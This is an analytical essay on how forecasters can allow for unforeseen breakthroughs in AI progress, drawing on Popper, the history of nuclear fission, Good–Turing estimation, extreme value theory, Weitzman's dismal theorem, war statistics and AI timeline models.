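Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find the laws by which history must unfold. One example was Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

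1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because it depends on such a theory.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Malthus predicted mass starvation by comparing population growth with the supply of resources, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Later discoveries could likewise upset a forecast that extends the trend in computing costs.

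The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it, and so would already have made it. For example, anyone who had explained in 1935, with good evidence, that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons would have discovered nuclear fission. Popper found the premise convincing in itself but admitted that this was not a logical proof, and he offered a longer, formal proof elsewhere. McDonough traces the premise to Popper's belief that the world behaves more like a cloud, which has no dependable mechanism, than like a clock. But even if the world did behave like a clock, predicting a discovery in full would still require stating it.

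That point supports only part of the premise. A forecaster can predict that knowledge will grow in some respect without knowing what will be discovered. Farmer and Lafond's random walk forecast the costs of 53 technologies reasonably well without any information about the inventions that would lower them. A forecaster can likewise estimate the chance of a tenfold improvement in one step by counting how often technologies have made one. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make. The claim that free electricity would cut the cost of AI computing by 7% is such a prediction.

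His argument still weakens estimates of how often discoveries occur, because a discovery can change the way research is done. If somebody built an AI system far better at research than people, the old rate would no longer apply. The date of that invention is also future knowledge. Forecasts can also change what they describe. McDonough points out that Marx's account of the weaknesses of capitalism gave capitalists a chance to correct them. Similarly, a widely believed forecast that power shortages will hold AI back would lead more engineers to look for ways around them.

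### Candidates missing from the list

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence about as well as the ones they accepted, including theories that later scientists adopted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Reasoning by elimination, which means accepting whatever remains after ruling out the rivals, is therefore reliable only if the right answer is among the options considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, notes that the physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked whether anyone would dare to claim that no other hypothesis was imaginable.

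Stanford was writing about scientific theories, and other philosophers dispute how much doubt his historical examples cast on current theories. Forecasters need only his historical observation, which also applies to inventions.

Suppose a forecaster names five possible causes of the next tenfold fall in the price of computing and gives them probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. These add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a cause nobody has thought of. If the chance of such a cause is 30%, the five should add up to only 70%, and the first should have 28% instead of 40%.

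The mistake gets worse as candidates fail. If the leading candidate turns out to be impossible, a forecaster with a closed list divides that candidate's 40% among the other four. A forecaster who had left 30% for unlisted causes would have given the leading candidate 28% (40% of the other 70%), and should now raise the share for unlisted causes to about 42% (30 ÷ 72).

Forecasters who work from an incomplete list of possible causes will underestimate the chance that any jump happens. If each of the five listed candidates independently has a 2% chance of succeeding within a decade, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If unlisted causes produce 30% of all jumps, the true chance of a jump is about 13.4%.

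### Good–Turing and the ten largest jumps

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list leaves out. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Given N observations, of which n₁ are the only example of their kind,

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N

One way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is to remove each past observation in turn and check whether its kind still appears among the rest. The kind will be missing only if that observation was its sole example. A birdwatcher who has seen 100 birds, five of them the only one of their species, should therefore expect about a 5% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species.

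The ten events that caused the largest historical jumps AI Impacts found can serve as the observations. If the two transatlantic telegraph cables share a cause and the other eight events each have a different cause, the chance that the next large jump has a cause not on the list is 8/10.

This figure depends almost entirely on how one classifies the causes. The two cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile could all count as technologies that gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. The Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge could count as extreme designs that somebody was willing to pay for. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBCO both came from new physics. Under this classification no event is unique, so the estimate falls to zero. Treating the two cables as separate inventions would instead give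 100%. Historians of technology don't have the kind of agreement about causes that birdwatchers mostly have about species.

The formula also assumes that the observations are random draws from a stable population. AI Impacts instead searched for jumps, and four of the ten observations are transatlantic records because of the measures it chose. Even with random draws and agreed classes, an estimate from ten observations would have a typical error of about 19 percentage points.

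A cause can be new to the list even if people had described it long before. Rocket engineers were discussing long-range missiles well before 1957, and aviators had been planning to fly the Atlantic before 1919. Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons and YBCO clearly depended on science that was missing ten years earlier. By that count, two in ten were surprises of the kind Stanford had in mind, although nuclear weapons were not a complete surprise. This share is no more precise than the 80%, but it is more relevant to AI.

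### Who could have foreseen nuclear energy

Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms held enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collected four decades of their speculation about using it. Ernest Rutherford, later the leading nuclear physicist of his time, wrote in 1904 that a small quantity of matter could supply a huge amount of energy if anyone learned to control how fast radioactive elements decay. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but nobody knew how to speed up radioactive decay.

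In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Even if each proton needed only 20,000 electron volts, the experiment used at least 100,000 times as much energy as it released.

In September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". According to Badash and colleagues, he limited the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this qualification and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford's biographer recorded a broader claim, that atomic energy was unlikely ever to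 have commercial value.

Rutherford was right about firing protons at nuclei, which has never become a source of power. He was less dismissive in private. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting by itself. Many accounts date the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, but the BBC's *A Point of View* (2013) puts it in early October.

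Szilard knew what the element had to do but not which one could do it. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong, and later indium. His 1934 patent also relied on particles that nobody had detected, such as pairs of bound neutrons. He later recalled asking the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but Weizmann could not raise the money. In the last days of 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

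That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron volts. Szilard soon cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

| Date | What physicists could have known | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Radioactive atoms store enormous energy | Any way to release it faster |
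| 1932 | Neutrons can enter a nucleus easily | A reaction that yields more energy than it uses |
| 1933–34 | A reaction that multiplies neutrons would sustain itself | An element that reacts this way |
| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Evidence that splitting releases more neutrons |
| Spring 1939 | Each split releases two or three neutrons | A working reactor or bomb |

Physicists could perhaps have filled the gap in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Badash and colleagues found little other speculation about splitting heavy nuclei, although the known masses of the elements already showed that splitting them would release energy. When Frisch told Niels Bohr about fission, Bohr exclaimed,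 "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier he had said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the use of atomic energy seemed.

The final steps were quick. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, saw the evidence for it a few hours later, and was soon talking about bombs. A working reactor followed in December 1942. A forecaster in 1933 could have named nuclear energy and described the kind of reaction it needed, but had no good way to predict when it would arrive. The evidence available in January 1939 gave forecasters nearly four years' warning of a reactor and more than six years' warning of a bomb.

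### Predictions that did not come true

Many confident predictions about the atom failed, so this story doesn't show that forecasters should trust visionaries over sceptical experts. Badash and colleagues quote a chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to take an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. The principle was sound, but a century later fusion still powers no ships. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, by contrast, was too pessimistic, expecting useful nuclear energy to arrive only after travel to the Moon.

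LK-99 and IBM's superconducting computer were also failures. Szilard himself was wrong about beryllium and indium. If only one in a hundred such proposals works, an expert who dismisses all of them will be right 99% of the time, even with no ability to spot the exception.

Experts can also give reasonable odds on each idea and still underestimate the chance that at least one succeeds. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi passed on the idea of a chain reaction, then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. If ten independent ideas each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. So an AI forecaster who has good reasons to doubt each known candidate, such as fusion or thermodynamic chips, should not conclude that a jump is very unlikely.

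### When the model itself is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation and its assumptions are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that they are not. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives an event a chance of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the chance of the event is one in a hundred. The total is

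0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's own figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the model's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

The same correction applies to the random walk from the previous section, which gave a technology about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ending up five times above its forecast after ten years. If there is a 10% chance that the technology has a 2% chance of a tenfold jump each year, the total chance is about 1.8%, or about 70 times higher.

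A 1% chance of a flaw may be reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Long arguments are riskier because each step could contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider, which put the risk of disaster at less than two in a billion per year, had about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

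Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have helped. He had worked from the planet's heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay adds to it. An unconceived discovery would also invalidate an AI forecast at the level of theory, as the copper oxides disproved the supposed 30 K ceiling on superconductors.

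For moderate probabilities, a flaw in a model could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower as that it is higher, and the correction is usually small anyway. But if a model gives one in a million, the true probability can be much higher and almost no lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies this reasoning to dangerous experiments, reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support on its own.

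A second argument helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. If they share an assumption, both could be flawed nearly 1% of the time. Forecasts based on time trends and on cumulative production tend to err together, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

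The formula's weakest part is the chance of the event if the argument is flawed. Forecasters have to guess it, because it depends on what the flaw is. In the first example, changing the guess from one in a hundred to one in ten would raise the total from about one in ten thousand to about one in a thousand.

### Hindsight and secrecy

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Szilard's patent looks prophetic now because readers can pick out the correct parts and ignore the imaginary particles, which nobody could do in 1934.

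AI forecasters have the same trouble judging their own misses. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, one of them regrets failing to foresee that ChatGPT would alarm the public, or that companies would connect early general-purpose systems to the internet. The writer feels that a little more effort would have been enough to predict these things, but admits that this may be hindsight bias. A commenter replied that he had described the commercial pressure to release such systems in work from 2015 and 2018. Another said he had owned the book containing the 2018 piece but had never seen the chapter. A correct prediction may therefore exist without reaching the people who need it, even though they could easily find it once they knew what to look for.

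Secrecy makes it even harder to say what people could have known. Szilard assigned his patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, and it was not published until 1949. In January 1939 the Columbia physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook that his group had agreed to keep its evidence for fission quiet. They had no real chance of suppressing the news, because Hahn and Strassmann had already published their result, other laboratories were confirming it, and Bohr and Fermi had discussed it at a conference in Washington. By 1945 secrecy was much tighter, and the public had almost no warning of a bomb that the people building it had expected for years.

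AI companies often keep their best methods secret, so an outsider's list of possible breakthroughs may omit some that a company is already testing or even using routinely. Secrecy can also make gradual progress look like a jump if a company improves a method in private for two years and then releases the result all at once.

### What more research could and could not reduce

Historians could estimate the rate of jumps more accurately by choosing technologies at random and agreeing on how to classify causes before looking at the results. With 100 jumps instead of ten, the typical error in the Good–Turing estimate would fall from about 19 percentage points to about 6 if the proportions stayed the same. Dated records of what experts thought possible, including ideas that failed, would limit hindsight bias. Outside inspectors with access to unpublished work could reduce surprises caused by secrecy.

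Experiments would also resolve some of the uncertainty about what a discovery will be. Szilard's planned survey of the elements would have included uranium and might have revealed the extra neutrons it releases in fission years before 1939. Such surveys are useful when someone has already described what to look for, as with room-temperature superconductors.

None of this would reveal a discovery that depends on an idea nobody has had. A larger sample of past jumps would not show that jumps will continue at the same rate, especially if AI does more of the research. Better checking can lower the chance that a forecast contains a flaw, but forecasters will still have to guess how large an error a flaw nobody has imagined would cause.

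## Tail-risk reasoning from finance, climate economics and the study of war

Insurers, climate economists and historians of war have to account for events larger than any on record. Their methods can help AI forecasters decide how seriously to take very large jumps. But the methods work best with hundreds of recorded events, and there are perhaps ten such jumps in the history of technology. A huge fall in the cost of computing may also bring a much smaller gain in capability.

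### A heavy tail estimated from ten cases

Suppose that every jump improves efficiency at least threefold and that the sizes follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that a jump exceeds x-fold is then

(3 ÷ x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, 3% of jumps exceed a hundredfold and 0.3% exceed a thousandfold.

Averages from this distribution never settle, because larger samples tend to contain larger extremes. With α = 1, the average of ten jumps is typically about 12-fold, of a hundred about 19-fold and of a thousand about 26-fold. The biggest of ten jumps is typically about 45-fold and makes up over a third of their total. A record without extreme jumps is also weak evidence of safety, since the first ten jumps have a 74% chance of including none above a hundredfold.

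Forecasters have to estimate α from past cases. The usual estimate divides the number of cases, n, by the sum of ln(size ÷ 3), and its standard error is about α ÷ √n. For ten cases and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.32. Within one standard error of that estimate, the share of jumps above a hundredfold ranges from about 1% to 9%. Within two, it ranges from about 0.3% to 28%. The average jump is finite only if α is above 1, so ten cases are too few to tell whether a finite average exists. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take a hundred cases.

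A single case can greatly change the estimated share of very large jumps. The six historical gains compared earlier with AI's growth range from threefold, for the superconductor YBCO, to 2,250-fold, for nuclear weapons. They give an α of 0.54, which implies that 15% of jumps exceed a hundredfold. Without nuclear weapons, α rises to 1.1 and the share falls to 2%. The six are not a random sample, so neither percentage is a forecast.

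### Loss limits in finance and insurance

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a distribution. Its central result, as Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, explain, is that the tails of very different distributions look alike. Above a high enough threshold, the amount w by which an observation exceeds the threshold approximately follows

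chance that the excess is greater than w = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent α is 1/ξ. An analyst can fit a curve to the extremes alone. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) says the Netherlands uses the theory to design dykes for higher seas than any on record.

Banks often limit risk with a measure called value at risk, the loss that they expect to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases that do exceed it. For a Pareto tail,

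expected shortfall = value at risk × α ÷ (α − 1)

The average loss beyond the limit is 1.5 times the limit when α = 3, three times when α = 1.5, and eleven times when α = 1.1. Two banks with the same value at risk can therefore have very different average losses beyond it. Taleb, Richman and colleagues point out in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that a change in the distribution can even make large losses rarer while raising the expected loss from them.

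Extreme value theory cannot make up for missing data. In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, Pasquale Cirillo warns that even a very large record of operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures, may be only anecdotal. A good record can also mislead. Taleb and colleagues note that the hedge funds with the best results turned out to be the most vulnerable in 2008. An insurer with thousands of claims can fit the theory's formula to the largest few hundred and discard the rest, but a forecaster with ten technological jumps has too few to discard any and can't check whether the threshold is high enough for the formula to apply.

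### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody can put a limit on the damage. His "dismal theorem" assumes that economists have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary. Averaging over all the plausible estimates makes the tail of the distribution heavier. For example, a bell curve whose spread is unknown turns into a curve where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size, more slowly than in a bell curve.

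In Weitzman's model this heavy tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, so each further step down the tail multiplies the harm. Suppose the chance of a disaster of size s falls as 1/s⁴ while the harm grows as e^s. A disaster of size 20 is 16 times rarer than one of size 10 but 22,000 times as harmful. As s increases, the harm eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite.

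Uncertainty about α also fattens the tail in the Pareto example. The table compares a forecaster who knows that α is 1 with one who estimates it from ten cases, using a standard neutral starting assumption.

| Size of jump | Chance if α is known to be 1 | Chance if α is estimated from ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100-fold | 3% | 5% |
| Over 1,000-fold | 0.3% | 1% |
| Over 1,000,000-fold | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

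The uncertainty less than doubles the chance of a hundredfold jump but makes a millionfold jump about 90 times as likely.

Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its current consumption, it should give up 83% of that consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The result depends heavily on this multiple, and nobody knows the right one. Weitzman argues that ignoring the worst outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail.

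William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem requires both a heavy tail and that people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. If they did, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a collision.

Nordhaus also checked the theorem against data. The worst declines in national output and consumption gave tail exponents between 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, Weitzman's result would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find (Weitzman used 2). Nordhaus also argued from ice cores that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by much more than 12 °C, whereas Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance of more than 20 °C.

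The data on national slumps are only partly reassuring, because a country in crisis can get food and money from abroad, and a ruined planet would have no outside help. But Nordhaus did show that the infinite loss depends on strong assumptions. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, argued that other mathematical structures would lead to similar conclusions, and wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular theorem. Nordhaus agreed that analysts must be careful to include extreme events.

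### The dispute over a decline in war

Cirillo and Taleb applied extreme value theory to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a ξ of about 1.5, or an α of about 0.67. Taken literally, this means that the average war kills an infinite number of people, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. For wars that would kill at least 145,000 people at today's population, this method gave an average of 37 million deaths, about twice the 18 million in the historical record. The recorded average is lower because no past war came close to killing everyone.

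These results bear on the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945, which the psychologist Steven Pinker had presented as one of several historical declines in violence. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and concluded that about sixty years without one proved little. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is 52%. Scaling past deaths up to today's population shortens the average wait to 35 years and lowers the chance to 18%. Luck is a reasonable explanation in either case, though less convincing in the second.

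Pinker wrote *Fooled by Belligerence* in reply to an earlier note by Taleb, which This View of Life reported on in November 2012. He described the long peace as a fact about the past, not a forecast, and gave evidence beyond the number of wars. He pointed out that developed countries had cut conscription and the share of income they spent on their armies, and that territorial conquest had nearly disappeared. He agreed that nobody can sum up the risk of war in one number, since war could become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. The economist Michael Spagat observes that Cirillo and Taleb mean only war when they write "violence", and that much of Pinker's book would stand even if war had not declined.

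Statisticians still disagree about whether war has declined. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests the long peace against simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changes, and counts only five large wars between 1940 and 2003. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) detected changes in the pattern of deaths in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards.

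Anyone who asks whether technological jumps have become rarer faces the same problem with far less data. Seven of the nine clear jumps that AI Impacts found since 1900 happened by 1960. If each jump were equally likely to fall before or after that date, at least seven of the nine would still fall before it 9% of the time.

### The case against single-number forecasts

Taleb and colleagues wrote their paper during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups were publishing single estimates of the number of deaths. They argue that nobody can forecast the average of a variable whose tail exponent is 1 or less, because that average does not exist. In practice they would extend the rule to exponents up to 2.5. At an exponent of 1.13, an average of about 10¹⁴ observations is only as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They think forecasters should instead estimate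 the shape of the tail, which is easier to learn from data. An event can then have well-understood statistics even though nobody can predict when it will happen or how large it will be.

They also object to forecasting tournaments, in which people give the probability that some event will happen by a certain date. The expected loss from events larger than K is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

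A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(X > K), the probability that damage X exceeds a threshold K. The expected damage from events past the threshold is K · P(X > K) plus the integral of P(X > x) from K to infinity, which accounts for the damage in excess of K. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, the integral is twice as large as the first term, and with α = 1.1 it is ten times as large.

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers defended forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's earlier research had identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate judgement about world events. The tournament questions were about the near future and usually had likelihoods between 10% and 90%, so they were never meant to measure extreme tails. But the paper argues that better judgement is useful however cautious a government wants to be. In an illustration based on the tournament results, when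 both groups catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 50% of the cases without a threat and ordinary forecasters in 67%.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that this advantage may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how quickly. Expertise also improves only some long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2023), which looked at forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

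The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities change decisions. Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to raise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock's team asks what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Both examples are fair, because the value of a forecast depends on the decision. If preparing costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared costs $50 billion, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%, so only the increase from 1% to 10% would change the decision. Under a heavy tail, however, the cost of being caught unprepared is the hardest number to estimate, and a tournament on yes-or-no questions doesn't provide it.

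### From the cost of computing to capability

Physical limits cap some gains in AI, much as the world's population caps the deaths in a war. Conventional chips can probably become only a few hundred times more efficient. If α is 1, raising the largest possible jump from a thousandfold to a millionfold increases the average jump only from 17-fold to 38-fold. But if α is 0.68, one standard error lower, the same change raises the average from 35-fold to about 350-fold. Nobody has established a comparable cap for algorithms, so a forecaster who chooses one faces Weitzman's problem of arbitrary cut-offs.

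Taking logarithms is more reassuring. Capability seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold gain adds a similar number of points to Epoch AI's index. If jumps in efficiency follow the Pareto distribution above, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail. For effective compute that grows g-fold a year,

chance that a jump exceeds T years of trend = 3^α × g^(−αT)

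for any jump above the threefold minimum. The table uses g = 30 and the range of α that ten cases allow.

| Tail exponent | Average gain in efficiency | Average jump in years of trend | Chance that a jump exceeds two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | infinite | 0.75 | 2% |
| 1 | infinite | 0.62 | 0.3% |
| 1.32 | 12-fold | 0.55 | 0.06% |

The average gain in efficiency may be infinite, but measured in years it stays between about six and nine months. So forecasters can say much more about how far a typical jump would advance capability than about how much it would cut costs. Nordhaus similarly noted in climate economics that Weitzman's result depends on whether the heavy tail applies to consumption or to its logarithm.

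This reassurance doesn't hold if the outcome depends on the amount of computing rather than its logarithm. If running an AI system becomes a hundred times cheaper, its owner can run a hundred times as many copies on the same budget. If the harm or benefit is proportional to the number of copies, then its distribution has a tail as heavy as that of the efficiency gains. More generally, if the effect grows as the gain raised to the power β, its tail exponent is α ÷ β.

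Thresholds can also make a small jump matter a great deal. A gain equal to eight months of progress at the trend rate might be enough for a system to finish long tasks without help or to defeat a safeguard. Its size in years would then be a poor guide to its consequences. Such a jump is most dangerous when current systems are already close to the threshold and people cannot reverse the effects in time.

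Feedback can fatten the tail again. If each advance in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further advance f times as large, then

total advance = first advance ÷ (1 − f)

Climate scientists use the same formula for warming that causes further warming. A small error in f changes the total much more when f is near 1 than when it is near 0, so even a bell curve of uncertainty about f produces a heavy tail in the total. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply an f of about 0.6 for AI research, which would make the total 2.5 times the first advance. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, f is close to 1 and the formula sets no limit on the total. Shortages of chips for experiments would slow the process, but the forecast would then depend on those shortages.

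A jump that changes the growth rate has a similar effect. Taleb and colleagues show that if a growth rate follows an exponential distribution, the quantity growing at that rate follows a power law, with a tail that gets heavier over time. If the uncertain extra growth averages 20% a year in logarithmic terms, the tail exponent of the total gain falls from 5 after one year to 1 after five.

The time available to respond also differs. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* reports Nordhaus's view that societies will learn about climate change in time to adjust their policies and avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman was less confident, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions. There would probably be at least a year or two of warning before a new AI chip arrived, but a new algorithm could spread in months.

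### Black swans and the limits of precaution

Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that is rare, has an extreme impact and seems predictable only in hindsight. The term fits a discovery nobody has conceived of much better than it fits the arrival of human-level AI, to which some people apply it. Many people have forecast human-level AI for decades, and companies are spending huge sums to build it. Tetlock and colleagues prefer a scale from white to black, and put COVID-19 near the white end because textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier. By that standard, a room-temperature superconductor would be a pale grey swan. Calling an event a black swan does not make it likely or provide an estimate of how large its impact would be.

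Some lessons from the other fields still apply despite the shortage of data. A forecaster of AI should report the chances of jumps of several sizes as well as a central estimate, because two forecasts with the same median can imply very different risks. Users should judge a forecast by how much harm its errors would do them. A forecast that is usually off by a few months may serve a company better than one that is usually exact but misses a two-year jump. Where the probabilities are very uncertain, a plan that works across many outcomes is safer than one tuned to the most likely date. For instance, a rule that requires stronger safeguards once a system passes a capability test works whether that happens in one year or six, provided the safeguards are ready.

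Tail arguments can justify almost any precaution. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a strict precautionary rule would let anyone with a frightening enough story veto any technology, and mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Pinker blames the same reasoning for the Iraq War and wasteful American military spending. Precautions can also have heavy tails, as Weitzman recognised when he asked how to compare the risks of climate change with those of nuclear power or engineering the climate.

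Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reply that they would apply strong precaution only to risks that multiply and threaten a whole system. They include pandemics, because each infection causes others, but not car accidents. Weitzman also distinguished between risks, judging a climate cataclysm about 10,000 times more likely over two centuries than a giant asteroid impact, whose frequency astronomers know fairly well. He was less worried about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tested countless genetic changes.

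These replies limit which precautions a tail argument can support, but they rely on judgements about probability, as Tetlock's team says they must. An AI system that can copy itself or speed up its own development might meet Taleb's test of a risk that multiplies, but a cheaper battery would not, however sharply its price fell. Anyone who wants costly precautions against an AI breakthrough should therefore explain how its effects would multiply, why people could not respond in time, and what the precautions might put at risk.

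## How forecasts of AI progress can allow for unknown breakthroughs

Most published forecasts of AI extend smooth trends and make no allowance for an unforeseen discovery. Some forecasters use judgement to adjust for unknown factors, but they more often move their dates later than earlier. Modelling unforeseen discoveries as sudden jumps in progress would hardly change the central date in a typical forecast, but it could change the chance of reaching the forecast milestone very early by a factor of about thirty, depending on inputs that nobody can measure well.

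### Where a breakthrough could enter the main forecasts

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. An early approach was to estimate how much computing the human brain does and predict when machines would match it. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, then projected when effective compute would reach that amount. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), her median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

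A breakthrough could affect Cotra's calculation by making chips cheaper, which would raise effective compute, or by introducing an unknown way of learning, which could lower the amount of effective compute needed. Her wide range for the amount needed partly covers the second possibility. But she projected steady improvement in hardware and algorithms, so her forecast includes no sudden jumps in effective compute.

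Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately ignored how close current systems are to AGI. He imagined somebody who had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. In the simplest version, each year is a trial that might have succeeded. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

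1 ÷ (1/p + n)

where p is the chance that the forecaster would have given the very first trial. Setting p to one half gives a classic rule by the mathematician Laplace. With 64 failures by 2020, that rule implies a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected it because nobody should have given AI's first year a 50% chance of success. He preferred a p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 is

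1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

Counting trials by researchers' work instead of calendar years raises this to 8%, and counting them by computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing fast. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

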